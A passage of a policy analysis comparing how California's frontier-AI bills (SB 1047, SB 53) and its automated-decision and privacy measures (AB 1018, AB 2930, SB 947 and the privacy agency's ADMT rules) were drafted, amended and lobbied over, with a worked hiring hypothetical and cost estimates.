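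SB 947's definition came almost word for word from an older provision of the Government Code, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. That provision required the state's technology department to inventory high-risk systems in state agencies by September 2024. AB 1018 used an expanded version of the same wording. The privacy agency instead defined ADMT by the processing of personal information, which is the subject of the agency's parent statute. The Civil Rights Council defined an ADS by its effect on employment benefits, a term from the council's existing regulations.

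This is fairly good evidence for the inheritance explanation. Lawmakers dividing AI into two subjects from scratch would probably have written one definition for automated decisions and used it throughout. The definitions look much more like institutions adapted the legal language they already had. The definitions don't explain why the Legislature wrote its frontier law separately, however, since it could have used any one of them to add a chapter on automated decisions to SB 53.

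### AB 1018's exclusion of generative AI

Of the automated-decision and privacy measures, AB 1018 came closest to separating what it covered from frontier AI. Its last text excluded any generative AI system that was "not intended or advertised" for a deployer to use in profiling people for consequential decisions. Profiling meant using someone's personal information to produce a score, classification or recommendation about them.

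The Assembly committee's analysis helps explain why drafters might have wanted this. It distinguishes predictive AI, which is trained on small, specific datasets to make recommendations, from generative AI, which is trained on massive datasets to produce text, images and other media. An ADS typically uses predictive AI, according to the analysis. By that distinction, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot makes a different kind of product from the developer of tenant-screening software, and can't easily write instructions for every decision a customer might use the chatbot to make.

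A landlord can paste applications into a chatbot and ask for a ranking, whatever its developer intended, and the exclusion didn't specify whose intention counted. "Advertised" suggests the developer's. On that reading, the chatbot wasn't a covered system, so the landlord would have owed applicants nothing under AB 1018. If the landlord's intention were enough to make the chatbot a covered system, the exclusion would have had little effect, because anyone who uses a chatbot to rank applicants intends to do so.

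The same landlord would have had duties if they had used an ordinary statistical program designed for some other purpose. AB 1018 covered systems that were either designed or used for profiling, and the developer's intentions could exempt a system only if it was generative AI. This exclusion was an odd way to protect applicants, because being rejected by a chatbot is no better for them than being rejected by another program.

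The exclusion also did not match SB 53's scope. It applied to generative models of any size, including many far too small for SB 53. A frontier model advertised for recruitment would have fallen under both laws, with its developer publishing a safety framework under SB 53 and sending instructions to employers under AB 1018. If lawmakers had designed the two bills as halves of one system, they would have had good reason to define general-purpose AI the same way in both. The mismatch suggests that they drafted the exclusion mainly to limit AB 1018.

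### An employer rejects 300,000 applicants

Suppose a large private employer in California uses a frontier model to screen job applicants in late 2027. The developer sells the model for general use and has never advertised it for hiring. The model wrongly recommends rejecting 300,000 people, and the recruiters follow its recommendations without reading the applications. Those people lose an average of $5,000 each in wages, or $1.5 billion in all.

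The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had found that the tool wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The company had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men.

The loss exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the law almost certainly doesn't treat it as a catastrophe, because the threshold counts only damage to property or loss of it. California courts have treated earned wages as property, notably in *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), a case about unpaid overtime. But the rejected applicants haven't earned any wages yet. They have lost the chance of a job they had no prior right to, and a court would have to interpret "property" very broadly to include that.

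Wrongly rejecting job applicants isn't one of the acts SB 53 lists. Theft is the closest, but neither the model nor the employer has taken anything from the applicants. The result would therefore be the same even if each applicant had lost $50,000.

The developer still has its ordinary duties under SB 53, including the transparency report on the model's intended uses. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to test whether the model performs well at hiring, or to report that it performs poorly.

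The employer's liability under the civil rights rules depends on why the model rejected people. If it marked applicants down for gaps in employment, and this excluded many more women than men, the employer would have to show that the criterion was job-related and necessary. If the employer couldn't, the applicants could seek their lost wages, and any failure to test the model would count against the employer. The developer would probably not be liable, since it sold a general-purpose tool and did no screening for the employer. But if the model had misread an unusual file format and missed people's qualifications, there might be no discrimination, and employers are generally free to reject qualified applicants for poor reasons.

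The privacy agency's rules apply in either case, because the recruiters aren't really involved in the decisions. The employer must do a risk assessment, notify applicants in advance and explain the model's role to anyone who asks. It might invoke the hiring exception to avoid offering an opt-out or an appeal, but that exception requires a tool that works, and a tool that has wrongly rejected 300,000 people arguably doesn't qualify.

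The employer could avoid most of these duties by having recruiters review every application properly. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. That much work is a reason to expect that large employers will often fall under the rules, and that some will exaggerate how carefully their staff look at the output.

How the privacy rules apply to the developer is less clear. A developer that makes ADMT available for significant decisions must give the employer facts for its risk assessment. But a company that offers a model for any lawful purpose could reasonably deny that it makes the model available for such decisions, particularly if its terms forbid using it for hiring decisions.

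SB 947's requirements for human corroboration and notice don't apply to the applicants the model rejects, because they cover discipline and dismissal but not hiring. SB 947 also forbids an employer to use an ADS to violate any employment or civil rights law, and that clause isn't restricted to firing, so it might cover hiring too. If it does, and the rejections were discriminatory and each counted as a violation, the $500 penalties would come to $150 million. A court might instead read the clause as protecting only existing workers, since the prohibitions next to it refer to an "employee" and a "worker". Under either reading, the clause wouldn't help applicants whom the model rejected by mistake but without discrimination.

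AB 2930 would have required the employer to assess the model for discrimination and to tell applicants that the model was being used, which might have exposed the problem earlier. On the more natural reading of AB 1018's exclusion, that bill would have required nothing of the employer or the developer, because nobody had advertised the model for judging applicants.

If the developer had advertised the model for recruitment, AB 1018 would have required instructions from the developer and advance notice from the employer. Rejected applicants could also have corrected errors and appealed, which would have most helped those whose files the model misread. But many of them might never have learned that they could appeal. Applicants were supposed to learn of this right from the employer's explanation of an adverse decision, but the bill excused employers from giving one when a system had sorted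 CVs by "bona fide occupational qualifications", a term it didn't define. The last amendments had also removed information about the right to appeal from the advance notice.

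## How the bills were narrowed and rewritten

California legislators rewrote these bills many times, and the drafts allow a direct test of one version of the coalition explanation, which is that bargaining separated frontier AI from automated decisions. If it did, an early frontier bill might have included duties on bias or privacy that a later version dropped. No known draft shows such a change. The drafts do show plenty of bargaining, but nearly all of it was about how strict each bill would be.

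### SB 1047's definition of harm

In September 2023, five months before SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlined future legislation without imposing any rules. His press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, describes most of what SB 1047 later contained: safety testing by frontier developers, liability for those who took too few precautions, identity checks on large cloud customers and a public computing cluster. Its examples of dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and phishing. The plan also covered the "unintended consequences" of a model's use, which could include biased output, but the release never mentions discrimination. Wiener said he would consult researchers, industry, security experts and labour leaders, but didn't mention civil rights groups.

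The first full text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dates from 7 February 2024. It defined "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. Those disasters fell into the same four groups as the final bill's critical harms: weapons, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous crime and anything else of comparable severity. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August, and none of the changes to the definition concerned bias.

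In February, a cyberattack or an autonomous crime counted under the bill only if it did at least $500 million of damage. By June, one that caused mass casualties also counted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, had objected to the dollar threshold in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It wanted the threshold removed for cyberattacks and crimes, and property damage to count for weapons. The Legislature made neither change, so the casualty test met the institute's objection only partly, if at all.

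The autonomous-crime clause changed more. The February version covered any conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. The June version, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered only serious or violent felonies. The California Legislature's final text covered more crimes than the June version, but only if they resulted in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It is unclear who asked for either change.

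These edits removed one possible application to privacy. Under the February wording, a model that could illegally eavesdrop on millions of conversations without human direction might have had a hazardous capability if the damage came to $500 million, even if nobody was injured or lost property. The earlier coverage of privacy seems accidental, since the February clause covered every crime in the Penal Code without singling out privacy, and the developer's duties concerned preventing enormous damage, not handling personal data.

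### The state body and penalties before harm

The February bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers, charge developers fees, and appoint a committee to advise the governor on AI emergencies. In June, the Assembly privacy committee moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, put it under a new five-member board, and let it update the bill's computing thresholds starting in 2027.

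The same committee added compulsory outside audits to SB 1047, starting in 2028. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in the spring, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested it too. The final bill moved the start date forward to 2026, for reasons that are unclear. So the bill became stricter in some ways while industry was lobbying to weaken it.

The February text also allowed the attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that broke the rules, even if no one was hurt. A company that skipped its safety tests could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. But a court could issue an injunction ordering a developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

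Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, objected to these penalties in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state should let companies write their own protocols and hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Under this proposal, the state would act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the Legislature made all of the company's proposed changes.

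The committee approved SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin credits discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, and doesn't name Anthropic. But many of the changes match requests in Anthropic's letter, and several requests that failed in 2024 match provisions of SB 53 a year later.

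| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a larger board remained and an existing agency took over its main duties | No such body |
| Limit enforcement before harm | No penalties without harm or imminent risk, but courts could still issue orders | Penalties for failing to publish or follow a safety framework, much as Anthropic had proposed |
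| Drop uniform pricing for models and cloud computing | Dropped | Absent |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Absent |
| Drop the open-ended harm clause | Kept | Absent |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours | 15 days |

The table shows that much of the disagreement was about when the state could step in and how much it could demand. None of Anthropic's requests concerned bias or the privacy of people subject to a model's decisions. The table doesn't prove that those requests shaped SB 53, because other companies and trade groups also wanted lighter rules, and Wiener drew on recommendations from experts the governor had appointed after the veto.

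The August amendments nearly reversed the February rules on enforcement. Penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, while injunctions became easier to get. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before any critical harm occurred. The amendments also strengthened the audits by letting the Government Operations Agency write binding rules for auditors, where the Division could only have issued guidance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic still listed this as a concern in late August.

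### SB 53, from whistleblowers to safety frameworks

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at frontier developers and planned CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Both provisions came from SB 1047. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 in that form. Wiener added the safety duties it is now mostly known for in July, after the governor's experts had published their final report.

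The July version required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general. It defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments that would exempt developers with annual revenue below $100 million, require developers to warn the authorities of imminent threats within 24 hours, and add annual outside audits from 2030. The committee chose 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

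Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The next analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the main changes and attributes them as a group to opponents' concerns, without linking any change to a particular opponent.

| Provision | July 2025, with committee amendments | September 2025 | Did the committee list it as a response to opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
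| Deaths or serious injuries needed | More than 100 | More than 50 | No |
| How the harm could arise | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | Only as part of "narrowing" definitions in general |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out or assisting one | Carrying one out without meaningful human oversight | Only as part of "narrowing" definitions in general |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million | Yes |
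| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Yes |

Unlike the other changes, the lower casualty threshold made the law cover more risks. The committee doesn't explain this change, and the reason for it is unclear.

The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" received less attention than the removal of audits, but it could matter a lot. Under the July wording, a model's thefts from thousands of people would probably have counted as one scheme, with the losses added together. It is unclear whether the same is true under the enacted wording.

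Wiener also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July wording required developers to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. Since September, either is reportable only if it involves death or bodily injury. The July wording might have required a report of the Hugging Face hack, if the hack counted as a loss of control and did any financial damage.

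The July version wouldn't have covered biased hiring either, because its list of "dangerous capabilities" was much the same as the list of acts in the final law.

### AB 331 and AB 2930

Bauer-Kahan's bills started much broader and shrank in a different way. AB 331, from January 2023, would have prohibited automated tools from producing unjustified differences in how people were treated. Deployers would have had to assess their tools and tell people when a tool made, or was a controlling factor in, a consequential decision about them. The bill never left the Assembly, although the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its April 2024 list of related bills that it died in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

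AB 2930 kept the assessments and notices. The spring 2024 version required developers and deployers to complete an assessment by the start of 2026 and repeat it every year. If the Civil Rights Department asked for an assessment, they had to provide it within seven days.

In August 2024, legislators narrowed AB 2930 to employment decisions, removing housing, credit and health care. The Senate did not hold a final vote before the session ended on 31 August. It is unclear who asked for the cut or whether anyone promised votes in return.

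A political bargain seems a more likely reason for keeping employment than a judgment about where people most needed protection. The Civil Rights Council had proposed its own rules on automated employment decisions that May. Lawmakers trying to fill gaps in the law would have had more reason to keep housing or credit, where no state agency was as far along.

### AB 1018

AB 1018 restored the wide coverage in 2025 and added independent audits to the assessments. When the bill came off the inactive file in August 2026, Bauer-Kahan gave up both the audits and the developers' own assessments.

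Under the 2025 version of AB 1018, a company selling tenant-screening software would have had to look for bias before a landlord used it. Under the last version, the software could have gone into use without that check, and rejected tenants would have had to notice and challenge problems themselves. Individual appeals work well for errors such as a misread payslip, but poorly for a tool that marks down one ethnic group by a few points, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

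The amendments didn't persuade OCBC or CalChamber. Bauer-Kahan had dropped the bill's testing requirements but kept the part CalChamber disliked most, its coverage of tools that only advise a human. She may have been responding to other opponents, the governor's office or worries about cost, but the drafts don't show which. The last version also included exceptions for hospitals. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, but that doesn't show that it asked for those exceptions.

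The session ended three days after the last amendments, and the bill died with it.

### SB 7 and SB 947

The version of SB 7 that Newsom vetoed in October 2025 had two main parts. The first banned employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire a worker, and required a human to review the decision if they relied primarily on one. The second required employers to tell workers in writing at least 30 days before they began using an ADS for decisions about their jobs, keep a list of the systems in use, and tell job applicants if a system would be used to help judge them.

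SB 947 kept the human review and the notice that accompanies a decision but dropped the advance notices. For example, a company that uses software to schedule shifts would have had to notify its staff under SB 7, but under SB 947 it would have to give notice only if it used the software to discipline or fire someone.

The changes in SB 947, unlike those in AB 2930 or AB 1018, can be compared with a public objection. In his veto message for SB 7, Newsom objected that the bill required notices even for innocuous tools and overlapped with the privacy agency's rules. SB 947 addresses the first objection with a later and narrower notice, and the second with provisions on other notice laws. Unions and employers may still have negotiated some of these changes among themselves, but the veto is enough to explain them.

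Newsom vetoed Wiener's broad frontier AI bill. Wiener returned the next year with a narrower bill that answered many of the objections, and Newsom signed it. Bauer-Kahan had no such guidance because none of her three bills reached the governor. She had to guess what would satisfy him while bargaining with opponents who could block a bill before it got to him.

### Whether a frontier draft ever covered bias or privacy

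SB 1047's February text, the March and June versions that committees summarised, and the final bill contain no duty to test a model for bias or to protect the personal data of people it is used to assess. The July and September versions of SB 53 contain no such duty either. An intermediate draft could have included one for a few weeks, but the committees described changes in enough detail that they would probably have mentioned it.

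The February text of SB 1047 required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banned "unlawful discrimination" by them "in determining price or access". In July, Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove the whole pricing section, and the August text no longer included it. A reader who searches the drafts for "discrimination" could easily mistake the removal of this pricing rule for industry bargaining away a civil rights protection.

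The clause was about competition. Wiener said it would give small startups the same opportunities as larger companies. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favour some customers over others. Read literally, the clause might also have stopped a developer from charging customers more because of their race. But it would not have applied to a bank that bought access on fair terms and then used the model to refuse loans to Black applicants.

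The February bill would mostly have reduced privacy. It required cloud companies to check large customers' identities, collect their payment details and internet addresses, and keep records of the checks for seven years.

Legislators had several opportunities to add duties concerning bias or privacy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 reproduced a White House statement of principles that called for data privacy and protection against algorithmic discrimination. The committee then suggested clearer standards, stronger oversight and possibly audits, but nothing on privacy or discrimination.

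The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of dangers ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction. When the committee summarized what the bill would do, it quoted only the part about losing control of AI and extinction. Bauer-Kahan's committee rewrote parts of SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. She was the legislator most likely to want bias covered, yet the committee used its amendments to add audits and adjust thresholds. She may have thought bias belonged in a separate law, or wanted to keep the subject for her own bill.

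The best opportunity to address both frontier AI and automated decisions in one bill came after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected, among other things, that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Wiener could have responded by including rules on such decisions in SB 53, but he again limited the bill to frontier models and catastrophic risks.

### Why narrow bills don't explain separate ones

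The amendments support the earlier caution that lobbying can narrow a bill without separating it from another. SB 53 had never covered bias, so removing audits from the bill did not take bias out of it. AB 2930 was narrowed to exclude housing and credit, but it had never covered bioweapons either.

The amendments seem to have made the two kinds of bill more alike. SB 53 and AB 1018 both lost their mandatory outside audits and were left largely with duties to disclose information. Business groups such as CalChamber opposed or sought changes to both bills, so it isn't surprising that both lost the audits.

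The drafts rule out the simplest coalition explanation, that a broad AI safety bill lost its civil rights provisions in negotiations. Wiener and his advisers may still have left bias out before they started writing because they expected it to bring new opponents, and that decision would not appear in the drafts. Anthropic reasoned this way about other subjects in its July 2024 letter, which warned that provisions outside the bill's "safety core" could antagonise stakeholders. By then, however, safety and bias had already been separate for at least ten months.

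The timing also fits the other two explanations. AB 331 was almost eight months old when Wiener published SB 294, so he could reasonably have thought bias already had its own bill. He may have left the subject to that bill as part of a deliberate division of labour, or just out of the usual courtesy of not taking over a colleague's topic.

Some bills from 2024 combined the two subjects. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes SB 892, by Senator Steve Padilla, as requiring the technology department to set safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards for AI services the state bought. SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, combined an analysis of AI threats to energy infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties, with risk checks on automated decision systems in state agencies.

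Both of those bills were largely about the state government's own use of AI. The state could set conditions for its own contracts and agencies without dividing private companies among several regulators. This gives the inheritance explanation some support, though two bills are a small sample. They also weaken the argument that the harms are too different to belong in one statute, because legislators were writing bills that combined them while SB 1047 was still in the Senate.

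## How the privacy agency's rules were made

The privacy agency's rules are the best test of the inheritance explanation, because voters gave the agency instructions on automated decisions years before anyone wrote a frontier AI bill. If the explanation is right, the rules should cover what those instructions cover and little else. The final rules mostly match this prediction, but earlier drafts also covered companies that train large language models. The agency removed most of that coverage after pressure from business groups, legislators and Newsom.

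### What Proposition 24 told the agency to do

Voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, almost three years before Wiener published SB 294. Its text, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), amended the state's existing privacy statute, created the agency and set out 22 regulatory tasks. One task was to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of ADMT, including profiling. The rules would require a business to give anyone who asked about a decision meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely outcome for that person.

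The act defined profiling as automated processing of personal information to evaluate things like a person's health, reliability or performance at work. It did not define ADMT, so the agency had to decide whether the term covered programs that only advise a human. This became one of the main disputes.

Another task was to require risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information significantly threatened people's privacy or security. The stated goal was to restrict or prohibit such uses when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Neither task mentions artificial intelligence.

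The act gave the agency some independence. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Members must not take instructions from anyone, although whoever appointed them can remove them at will. The Legislature can amend the act by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Courts might have struck down a law that cut back the agency's mandate, so opponents of the rules had good reason to lobby the board directly.

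### The drafts of 2023 and 2024

The act set a July 2022 deadline for its regulations, but the agency was still inviting early comments on ADMT in February 2023. Its first draft, *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2023), went to the board that September. It defined ADMT as any system that processes personal information and uses computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". A tenant-screening score would have counted even if the landlord gave it little weight. The draft also defined artificial intelligence, with large language models as an example, and would have required any covered business that trained AI on personal information to conduct a risk assessment.

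In December 2023, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* proposed giving people notice before a business used ADMT, a chance to opt out, and an explanation on request. These rights would apply to important decisions about work, housing, credit and similar goods, to the profiling of workers and students, and to profiling in public places, for example with facial recognition. The draft also let the agency's board choose whether to cover behavioral advertising, profiling of children under 16, and the use of personal information to train ADMT.

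The California Privacy Protection Agency's staff slides for the same meeting, *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023), cited the voters' instruction on access and opt-outs as the legal basis for all this.

The next version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), narrowed the definition of ADMT in March. A tool that advised a human counted only if its output was a "key factor" in the decision. A landlord would still have been using ADMT if they relied mostly on a screening score, but not if they only glanced at it. The draft also let businesses refuse an opt-out if they offered an appeal to a human, or if they had tested the tool for accuracy and bias and used it only for hiring or for allocating work and pay. It moved behavioral advertising and training into the main text and barred businesses from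 refusing an opt-out from either.

In November 2024 the board voted to begin formal rulemaking. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) kept the March definition and covered uses. It also gave examples to show when an ordinary spreadsheet counts as ADMT. A company that runs a regression in one to find what its best managers have in common, then promotes junior staff who share those traits, is using ADMT, but a manager who uses one to combine colleagues' ratings of each candidate is not.

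| Version | Which tools counted as ADMT | Uses people could opt out of | Training on personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Any that made a decision or helped a human make one | Not yet drafted | Risk assessment for training any AI or ADMT |
| December 2023 | Same | Important decisions; profiling of workers, students and people in public; advertising as an option | Opt-out from ADMT training as an option |
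| March 2024 | Those that made the decision or were a key factor in it | Important decisions; the same kinds of profiling; advertising | Opt-out from training ADMT for some uses; risk assessment for those uses and for language models |
| November 2024 | Same | Same | Opt-out as in March; trainers of some AI had to explain its limits to users |
| Final, 2025 | Those that replaced or substantially replaced a human | Important decisions only | No opt-out; risk assessment for some uses |

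### What the agency removed in 2025

The agency published a much narrower text in May 2025. Mondaq (2025) reports that it limited ADMT to technologies that "replace or substantially replace" human decisionmaking, and the final rules keep that wording. This was probably the most important change. Under the November text, an employer that read each application but treated a score as the main factor would have had to give applicants a notice and an explanation. The final rules require neither if there is proper human review. The final list of covered decisions also omits insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries and medicine, which the 2024 drafts included.

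Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025) lists the removal of behavioral advertising and of references to artificial intelligence among the main changes. Earlier drafts contained both, but removing them had quite different effects.

Removing the term "artificial intelligence" changed little for people subject to automated decisions, because the definition of ADMT covers any technology, not only AI. The term had mainly affected the duties of companies that train AI or supply it to others.

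The advertising change removed a right proposed in the 2024 drafts, which would have let people refuse profiling based on a single company's own records, such as a supermarket's use of their past purchases to choose which advertisements they see. Proposition 24 already let people stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across different companies' sites.

The rules still cover some model training. People lost the proposed right to keep their data out of training, but a business must still do a risk assessment if it uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or similar tools. Training a language model no longer requires an assessment unless the business intends the model for one of those uses or permits others to use it that way.

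Two other changes weakened the rules without altering whom they covered. The drafts up to November 2024 banned a business from processing personal information if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final rules describe preventing such processing as the goal of a risk assessment, which is closer to what Proposition 24 says. The March 2024 draft also required employers to test hiring tools before relying on the exception from opt-outs, but the final rules let them claim it without testing.

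The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the final text unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025). The state's rule-review office approved it on 22 September, and the agency announced the approval the next day.

### What the agency thought the rules would cost

California requires an economic assessment for any regulation with an expected impact above $50 million in a year. The agency estimated how many businesses each requirement would apply to and what compliance would cost them, then modelled the wider effects on the state's economy. It estimated that the whole package, including annual cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of roughly $1 billion a year over ten years. It also predicted that the state would initially lose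 98,000 jobs.

The agency compared these costs with a reduction in losses from cybercrime, which it estimated at $1.5 billion in the first year and $66.3 billion by 2036. The later figure depends heavily on guesses about how many attacks the audits would prevent. It also doesn't show whether the ADMT rules were worthwhile, since better cybersecurity doesn't make hiring software fairer. The assessment gave no comparable figure for the value of explaining or correcting a decision.

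Business groups cited the cost and job figures in opposing the rules, and argued that the true costs would be higher. In spring 2025 the agency estimated that its revisions would cut the first-year cost of the package by about 64%, to roughly $1.2 billion. The estimated cost of the ADMT rules alone fell from $834 million to $143 million.

Most of that saving came from covering fewer businesses. The agency expected that about 90% of those subject to the earlier ADMT rules would not be covered by the new ones. The revised estimate includes the money companies save by not sending notices, but not the effect on the people they judge, who no longer receive them. Despite the lower estimate, the state chamber of commerce predicted "significant harm" to the state's economy on the day the board adopted the rules (CalChamber, 2025).

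### Who pressed the board, and when

LAist reports that businesses and their representatives submitted 90% of the comments on the draft rules before the privacy agency held listening sessions around the state in 2024, according to Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director.

Their main legal argument was that the agency was exceeding its mandate. CalChamber argued that voters had given the agency a narrow power over access and opt-outs, and no authority over AI in general. A comment dated 19 February 2025, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), made a similar point by citing the state law that invalidates regulations that conflict with the statute authorizing them. In its own formal comment, CalChamber (2025) cited the section of Proposition 24 that directs the agency to consider the impact on business and innovation.

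The argument about the mandate is fairly strong against duties on AI as such, but much weaker against rules for tools that advise a human. Voters told the agency to regulate ADMT "including profiling", and they defined profiling to cover evaluating or predicting things about a person, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Consumer Watchdog holds that the act gave the agency broad authority over automated decisions. The mandate therefore didn't require the board to narrow its definition in 2025. Pressure and cost better explain that choice.

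Some of the pressure came from legislators. Eighteen of them signed a letter on 19 February, the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), which criticised the proposed rules and pointed to the many AI bills the Legislature had considered in 2024. The lead signer, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the chamber of commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The signers presumably agreed with the letter, but it is poor evidence of their independent views on how the state should divide responsibility for AI. The Legislature had failed to pass AB 2930 six months earlier, so if the agency had left the subject to legislators, much of it would have remained unregulated, at least for the time being.

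MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025) reports that the board told staff to revise the proposals at a meeting in early April. A coalition of labour, privacy and digital rights groups tried to stop the retreat with a letter on 15 April, published by EPIC (2025). It urged the agency to continue the rulemaking "as directed by the state's voters", an appeal to Proposition 24, which the other side was also invoking.

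Newsom's letter followed on 23 April, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. He warned of unintended consequences and substantial costs, and said the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, who said that the letter repeated industry talking points and that the agency had broad authority. Tom Kemp, who had succeeded Soltani, answered only that the agency was still refining the draft and was grateful for the governor's engagement.

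Newsom's public letter can't have prompted the board to start narrowing the rules, because the board had ordered revisions almost three weeks earlier. But he wrote that his office had been raising the same concerns with agency staff for a year. He may have had considerable influence in private, particularly as he could remove two of the five board members. By 2 May, EPIC (2025) was complaining that the draft had become much weaker since the April meeting. When Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October, he cited its overlap with the rules, which he had pressed the agency to narrow.

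### The reasons board members gave

Alastair Mactaggart was the board's most prominent critic of the drafts, even though he had been the proponent of Proposition 24. He cast the only vote against starting formal rulemaking in November 2024. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, he thought the board was going further than the statute allowed and burdening businesses too much. KQED reports that in April he also worried that lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork.

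These reasons differ in kind. If the statute didn't authorise a rule, the board had to drop it regardless of the politics. The fear of lawsuits was a judgment about the strength of the agency's opponents, and would have applied even to a rule the agency expected to defend successfully. Mactaggart's view of the mandate carries less legal weight than one might expect from his role, because courts interpret a ballot measure mainly by its text and the materials voters saw, not by what its proponent later says he meant.

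According to Consumer Watchdog, the agency said it narrowed the rules to make them simpler and cheaper for businesses. The board also had to finish by November 2025, a year after publishing the formal proposal, and a long dispute could have forced it to start again.

The changes to the text show that the board did not ignore the requests from CalChamber, Newsom and the legislators, though it did not abandon the rules altogether. After the final vote, CalChamber said that these requests "seem to have fallen on deaf ears".

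### Whether the agency could have regulated frontier developers

The agency proposed duties that would have applied to some frontier developers, though it never proposed rules on catastrophic risk. Under the September 2023 draft, a business that trained an AI system on personal information and let others use the system would have had to tell them which uses were appropriate and record how it would limit them to those uses. By March 2024 the agency had narrowed the list of AI systems whose training would require a risk assessment, but the list still included any capable of "the operation of generative models, such as large language models".

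One part of these drafts might have been stricter than SB 53 for a company like OpenAI. The company would have had to assess whether the privacy risks of training a model outweighed the benefits, and could not have gone ahead if they did. SB 53 contains no such ban. But the company would have made this assessment itself, and would almost certainly have concluded that the benefits were greater.

The drafts would still not have covered most of what SB 53 addresses. A model can learn to help with biological weapons from scientific papers that contain hardly any personal information. The privacy statute also excludes much of what people have made public themselves, including on ordinary web pages. The duties would have applied most clearly to private data, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. The drafts listed physical harm among the effects a business might consider, but only harm that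 resulted from processing personal information.

Proposition 24 would probably not have allowed the agency to go much further. It authorises risk assessments for processing personal information, in which businesses weigh the risks to the people the information is about. A rule requiring developers to test whether a model could attack a power grid would have had almost no connection to that purpose. The agency could have defended a privacy assessment for training language models much more easily, so the limits of Proposition 24 don't fully explain why the final rules no longer require one for language models in general.

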